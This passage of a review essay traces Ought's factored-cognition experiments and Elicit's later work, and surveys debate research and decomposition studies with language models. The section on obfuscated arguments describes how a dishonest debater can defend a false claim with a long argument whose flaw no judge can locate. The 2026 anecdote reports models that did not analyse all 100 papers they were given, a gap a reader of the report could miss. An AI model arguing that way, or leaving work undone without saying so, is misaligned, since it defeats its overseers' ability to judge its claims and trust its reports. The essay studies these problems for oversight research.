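In the August 2022 discussion, somebody asked why Ought didn't work on alignment directly. Besides the help with choosing tasks, Ought mentioned faster feedback and said its approach required people who cared about good reasoning and wanted to apply it to hard problems. It also thought that alignment research would eventually have to work in practice, and that some groups should develop theory and applications together. Ought hoped Elicit would show that there was a safer way to do certain complex tasks, and that others would copy it out of self-interest because it worked well.

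Ought also saw risks in combining research with a product. Users might want features that taught Ought nothing about alignment, while impressive research might be of no use to them. Sometimes the best way to improve the product might be to use a larger model. Models were also barely good enough to replace crowd workers, which limited what Ought could learn from them. And a team that believed in dividing up tasks might do it even where it didn't help. Ought thought the combination had worked well for it so far, but could easily imagine it doing harm in other teams. It expected these choices to be harder as a for-profit company.

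On 25 September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, which had become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Most of Ought's staff moved to the company. Evans, Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the decision as an independent board, and Ought said they had no conflicting interest in it. Elicit had raised $9 million, and Ought kept a share of the company. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years, but might resume its work if Elicit made a profit.

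In August 2022 Elicit had about 10,000 monthly users, and when it became a company it put the figure at over 200,000 researchers. This rapid growth shows that people found it useful, but they may have come for the search and the summaries, so it is weak evidence of how far thinking can be divided.

### Elicit in 2026

In June 2026 Stuhlmüller and Byun discussed their approach again in *Radically Better Reasoning*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host said Elicit was by then working with seven of the 20 largest life sciences companies. Stuhlmüller joked that they had been "young and naive" when they argued for supervising the process. He thought the justification had held up, but that it was still an open question how much people should check a system's process and how much they should check its results.

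As a recent example, he said his team had asked several AI systems, including Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When the team asked how many papers they had analysed, models answered that they had not done all 100. This anecdote comes from a company with a rival product, but it illustrates a real difficulty, because a reader of the finished report could not easily notice the missing papers.

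Elicit began rebuilding its product in the spring of 2025 to deal with this. A model now plans the work by writing a short program in a language Elicit designed. The program might call for one model to screen every paper and another to extract data from the rest. Ordinary software then runs it, so no paper gets skipped. Byun said that document 9,999 goes through the same process as document 5. This resembles Ought's design from early 2018, except that a model now writes the algorithm. The software guarantees only that each step runs, and a model can still misread a paper, as one did with the identical bottles in the azithromycin trial.

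Screening thousands of papers in the same way is also easy to divide into pieces, because each paper needs little context from the others. Stuhlmüller found models much weaker at tasks like planning a company's strategy. He thought that checking parts of such a plan, such as whether its claims are consistent, was fairly manageable, but that reducing the whole plan to steps somebody can verify was much harder.

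Combining the results is also difficult. When a friend had cancer, Stuhlmüller used Elicit to collect research on treatments and still had about 5,000 papers after filtering. He doubted that a model could reason coherently about all of them at once. Elicit was therefore working on what he called world models, collections of notes, diagrams and tables that models update as they read and that people can inspect. If a new paper changes one part, the models have to update the others to match, much as a change in one workspace could make others stale in Ought's 2018 plan. Stuhlmüller said Elicit had not yet solved this problem.

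## What others concluded, and similar tests with language models, 2020–2026

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that Ought's experiments had failed predictably. He compared Christiano's tree of people, each given a few minutes, to an infinite bureaucracy, and thought that people who had worked at a firm with more than a dozen employees already knew how badly humans divide up intellectual work. His essay was deliberately one-sided, and he said it gave his intuitions, not his considered view.

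Wentworth's evidence from Ought came from Relay. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work. Eventually someone, usually the same person each time, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in one turn. Wentworth thought this account basically matched the published results. It does match the low success rate and the messy documents, but some chains built on earlier turns, including one whose answer was off only in the eighth decimal place. Relay was also Ought's loosest test of factored cognition. Wentworth didn't discuss the exam-passage trees or the experiments on judging, which were closer to Christiano's scheme.

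Wentworth based most of his case on ordinary business. A company owner knows what she wants from a contract and her lawyer knows the law, but he expected an owner who is also an expert in contracts to write a much better one than the two together. He had seen the same with product designers who can program. He argued that people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries and still have no general solution. He accepted that some work divides well, such as work on assembly lines. But he argued that aligning AI this way would mean dividing nearly every subproblem, and that the result could be spoiled by a single subproblem that people can't split without missing something crucial.

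An engineer who replied to the essay wrote that ten people can design a better device than one, but only because they constantly explain things to each other until their knowledge overlaps. For example, a problem with a laser may be easiest to solve by changing an algorithm, but nobody will notice this if the person working on the laser knows nothing about the algorithm. He expected the project to collapse if 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

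### Whether a tree of copies would behave like a company

Stuhlmüller objected that a rant leaves others to correct its errors and write the balanced version. Wentworth accepted the criticism but thought the intuitions were worth making public. The other replies were mostly about how a company differs from a tree of identical, well-meaning workers.

Wei Dai pointed out that economists explain much of the inefficiency in organisations by conflicts of interest, whereas workers in Christiano's scheme all want the same thing and their labour is practically free. Wentworth answered that people with a common goal still lack information about each other's work. He had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who were mostly not pursuing their own interests. Another participant described housemates who trusted each other but still spent hours each week early in the pandemic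 negotiating what was safe. They saved a great deal of time by switching to a charge for each unit of infection risk.

Wentworth also worried about persuasive messages. A worker far down the tree might ignore her subquestion and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is convincing, the workers above her pass it on. In a huge tree, workers send many such messages, and the most convincing ones reach the top whether or not they are true, without anyone having to intend it. Dai was also sceptical of Christiano's scheme, but thought Wentworth had not explained why shared goals and unlimited free labour would not be enough to overcome the problems of real organisations.

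Wentworth found Rohin Shah's argument more convincing: if every worker is a copy of one model, developers can put a lot of effort into a good way of working together and teach it once, whereas a company has to train every employee. Wentworth replied that if the scheme depends on this, testing such methods on people should be a high priority, and he credited Ought with having roughly done so. However, Relay was a poor test of such methods because the average volunteer played fewer than three turns.

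### Which results would have counted against the idea

Shah had predicted Relay's difficulties before anyone played. He expected a chain to need more than 50 times as long as he would need alone for one of the harder problems, or over 250 hours (1,500 ten-minute turns). A 45-minute problem seemed much more feasible to him, though he thought the fifth player might ignore the earlier notes and work out the answer, much as Wentworth's informant later described.

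Shah also didn't expect a small group of people without extra tools to solve the hardest exercises in a textbook, and he doubted that Ought expected this either. Ought had talked from early on about using caching and machine learning to make much larger trees possible. He thought Ought chose tasks where success would support a case for safety, but where failure would not show that factored cognition was unworkable.

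This is a reasonable account of Ought's plans, but if small groups were always going to fail at hard tasks, their failures can't count against the idea. Wentworth's position has the opposite weakness. A group could succeed at 50 kinds of problem, and he could still expect the next one to be hard to divide into pieces. Asked what would change his mind, he said it would be finding that his examples from business had never happened or were extremely unusual, which none of Ought's experiments could have shown.

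Some results would have mattered to both sides. The idea would have gained support if the ratio of a practised team's work to one person's had stayed about the same from ten-minute to ten-hour questions, and lost support if the ratio had risen steeply. Shah's forecast implied a high ratio for a long problem, but he expected players to find better strategies over time, so only a team with a lot of practice could have tested the forecast.

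The other useful result would have come from comparing judges who see a whole argument with judges who see one step, which the film-review experiment did not do. If the judges who saw the whole argument did better, and their lead grew as arguments got longer, isolation would be the likely cause.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In Ought's film-review experiment, the expert who opposed a false claim usually knew why it was false, even if the explanation didn't fit into 200 characters. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a worse problem from debate experiments with human judges and debaters. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument for a conclusion that both debaters know is false, in which only a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

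They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. An honest debater can show that it is not prime by running a standard test and proving that the test works. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks a number X, and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but she can't say which. If she could always tell which part of a range contains the smaller factor, she could find that factor by halving the range about a thousand times, and nobody knows a fast way to find it.

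The physics questions in their experiments allowed similar tricks without any cryptography. The dishonest debater starts from the answer he has to defend and picks a related claim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if his answer is wrong. He supports that claim with another chosen in the same way, and so on. After many rounds, either he is defending something true, or he has collected enough substantial false claims to support almost any conclusion, without needing to know which of his claims are false.

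The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano published, less than half of the tree contained about 30 claims. The largest disagreement at the bottom was between estimates of 96% and roughly 100%. An argument that needs 30 independent steps, each 96% likely to hold, is only 29% likely to hold, so a judge who can't tell 96% from 100% can't tell whether to believe such an argument. Barnes and Christiano thought that judges would often need to be at least 99% confident in a step, which was probably unreasonable to expect. Ought's judges often disagreed widely about the same few quotes.

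Judging every step, as Ought did with film reviews, gives some protection against a false step, because someone will at least look at it. There is almost no protection when judges follow a single branch, because the honest expert no longer knows which branch to choose. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or stays valid unless it contains many flaws. If developers can check every step, they don't need a debate, because they can have both sides write out their complete arguments and train a model to check them as a human would.

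The problem also limits the benefit Ought hoped to get from experts. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts can be justifiably 90% sure of far more answers than they can defend with steps a layperson could check. An expert's confidence may come from concepts and experience that such an argument leaves out. The long argument that a layperson can follow may differ so much from the expert's own thinking that she can't spot a mistake in it.

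### A protocol that asks for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025, revised July 2026) is the most developed theoretical reply. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach something a human can judge. Alice gains reward in proportion to Bob's error if she has the direction right, and loses reward in the same proportion if she has it wrong.

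Suppose Alice has made ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides a flaw in the same way one level down, his error there shrinks to about one point. She therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't locate. In code review, Alice is the programmer. If she submits one huge function that probably has bugs somewhere, the reviewer can give it a low probability of working even if he hasn't found one of them. She can win only by providing tests that show he is too doubtful.

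Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can limit how much Alice gains from false answers without using much more computation than she does, as long as each claim has only a few subclaims. Their bound on his computation includes the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per claim. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

An honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities can't greatly change the conclusion. Stability depends on the same number ρ that Li and colleagues use for single-path debates. If a claim needs all q of its subclaims to be true, ρ equals q, because an error in any one of them overturns the claim. In a tree with d levels, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. If each claim needs all three of its subclaims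 and the tree has five levels, that is 1/729, when the last round alone is worth up to 1. The protocol saves a lot of work only when ρ is much smaller than q, as when many independent pieces of evidence support each claim.

Bob will defeat an unstable argument even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish correct unstable arguments from false ones. Three of the co-authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the main theorem.

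Barnes admired the proof but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. Her concern had always been how to accept long honest arguments while rejecting dishonest ones that look the same, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't do that. She conceded that the honest debaters in her experiments might have found more stable arguments by using several independent lines of evidence. The theorem doesn't establish how many real questions have stable arguments.

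### What isolation costs a language model

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) came close to comparing isolated workers with workers who can see everything. The researchers gave an early Anthropic language model 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether two bands had the same number of members.

In the factored method of Radhakrishnan and colleagues, the model first writes a list of subquestions. Fresh copies of the model then answer them, each given only its own subquestion. A subquestion can refer to another's answer before that answer exists, like a pointer in Patchwork. The model updates the list as answers arrive, then uses them to answer the original question. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this method with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and with a version in which the model writes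 and answers subquestions in one continuous text.

| Method | Correct answers | Change in accuracy with a misleading hint |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, no reasoning | 79.7% | −10.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | −11.3 |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | −16.0 |
| Subquestions answered in isolation | 81.8% | −3.6 |

Isolating the subquestions lowered accuracy by about four percentage points, or about 46 of the 1,200 questions, compared with answering them in one text. But it made the model much less vulnerable to misleading context, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, because the copies that answered subquestions usually didn't receive the suggestion. Stuhlmüller had given a related reason for separating steps: if a step can't use the larger context, the written reasoning has to contain whatever led to the conclusion. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted mistakes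 into the reasoning, the final answer changed more often with isolated subquestions than with step-by-step reasoning, which suggests that the model relied more on its written reasoning in the first case.

The model could answer nearly 80% of these questions without any subquestions, so the experiment measured how much isolation hurt performance on fairly easy questions. It couldn't show whether a group can do more than one worker can. The model that split the questions also saw each one in full, and nobody tried to mislead it with false subanswers.

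More recent work has examined whether irrelevant text hinders a model. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) presented the same problems alone, next to a second problem, after a long passage of Shakespeare, and later in a conversation, and found that the extra context shortens a model's reasoning. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the model opens a separate context for each subproblem, uses only that context to solve it, and returns only the answer. This closely resembles Ought's workspaces, but the separation applies in training as well as in use.

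### Pointers for very long texts

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system from MIT that uses Ought's other device for narrow views, the pointer. A program stores the user's text in a variable and gives the model only basic information about it, such as its length and first few words. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, cut it up and send the pieces to other models. It can put these calls in a loop, so a few lines of code are enough to have a long document read in full. The results go into new variables, and the main model sees only a short extract of anything it prints.

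This resembles Ought's worker who opens the first sentences of *Atlas Shrugged* and passes on a pointer to the rest. The system worked on collections of 6 to 11 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), too many for GPT-5 to read at once. Zhang and colleagues also varied how many levels of calls the system allowed, a comparison that had been inconclusive in the film-review experiment. At depth 0 the model can use code but can't call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths the models it calls can make calls of their own. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

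| Model and task | Whole text at once | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, combining facts from nearly every line | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, comparing nearly every pair of lines | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5, questions about computer code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, combining facts | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
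| Qwen3-Coder, comparing pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, questions about code | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

More levels helped GPT-5 a lot with pairs, though this result comes from only 20 questions. With single lines, they hardly helped beyond depth 1. Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, often did worse with more levels. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to its frequent coding errors, which spread when the models it called also had to write code. Depth therefore seems to help only if the workers are reliable enough. Similarly, mistakes at the bottom of Ought's trees could undo good work higher up.

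In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 long problems made of connected subproblems. When the model could use code and call other models, its overall score rose from 38.7% to 50.6%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When they added hints on how to split up the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%. The model could do much of the work once somebody had told it how to divide the problem. Ought had wanted to learn whether workers could divide problems themselves.

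Unlike Ought's workers, the main model can look at any part of the text. Nobody gives it false answers, so the tests cover factored generation but not judging answers.

### A million steps without a mistake

The most extreme division so far gives each worker a single move in a puzzle. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model. For each move, it gave fresh copies of the model the general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. Each copy returned the next move and the new positions.

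MAKER relies on ensembling. It keeps asking for answers until one is ahead of every other by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one tempting wrong answer, the vote chooses correctly with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Without voting, a model that gets one move in a thousand wrong would have almost no chance of completing a million moves correctly. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Even with a 5% error rate, a lead of six would give about a 98% chance. Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three, and the system completed the puzzle without an error.

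These figures assume that mistakes are independent, and for this task they mostly were. In two runs over 10,000 random moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. Some moves still produced repeated mistakes, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, because these more often came from confused reasoning. Neither discarding answers nor adding votes would help against a malicious expert who misleads every judge in the same way. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) attributes MAKER's success to combining small steps with a check on each one, but leaves general debate out of its mathematical model because debaters can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

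MAKER resembles Elkins's lambda-calculus test more than the exam-passage experiments, because its workers follow a known procedure. Meyerson and colleagues chose this design to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. They said the central open question was whether there are important problems that cannot be divided this way, or whose division would take too much computation to find. In preliminary work, they also had models propose ways to split a problem and vote on the proposals. They reported promising results on multiplying large numbers, the kind of task Ought had used to illustrate its design.

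### What gets lost between agents

The Towers of Hanoi also suits small steps because a short list of disk positions contains everything the next worker needs. In other tasks, each handover loses information. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites a planning test, PlanCraft, in which every way of sharing the work among several AI agents did worse than a single agent, with losses ranging from 39.1% for a mixed arrangement to 70.1% for agents working independently. It explains that each step depended on the one before, so the handovers added work without adding information or abilities. But MAKER's moves depend on each other just as strictly, so dependence between steps can't by itself make a task hard to divide. The difference may be how much a worker has to know about the earlier steps.

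*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) describes a small case of such a loss. A user wanted a task called "Improve total visits" added to a colleague's list if a website had received more than ten visits on any day since 17 September. The models correctly found that it had, and worked out the deadline. But one run ended with a message that the model could not create the task, which the analysis attributes to details lost when the work was passed along.

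Agent teams have become much larger than Ought's groups, but a team's success is evidence about factored cognition only if each member saw only a small part of the task. Many teams share files or message boards, so an agent may have seen far more of the project than its own assignment. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a research team with up to 16 subordinate agents per question and a shared board for their findings. A lead agent can mark a subtask as isolated, so that the agent working on it can post to the board but can't read it. This is meant to keep the agents from settling too early on the same answer, whereas Ought isolated people to find out how little context they could work with. The system also starts a reviewer that has not proposed an answer, so it has none of its own to defend when it judges the others' work.
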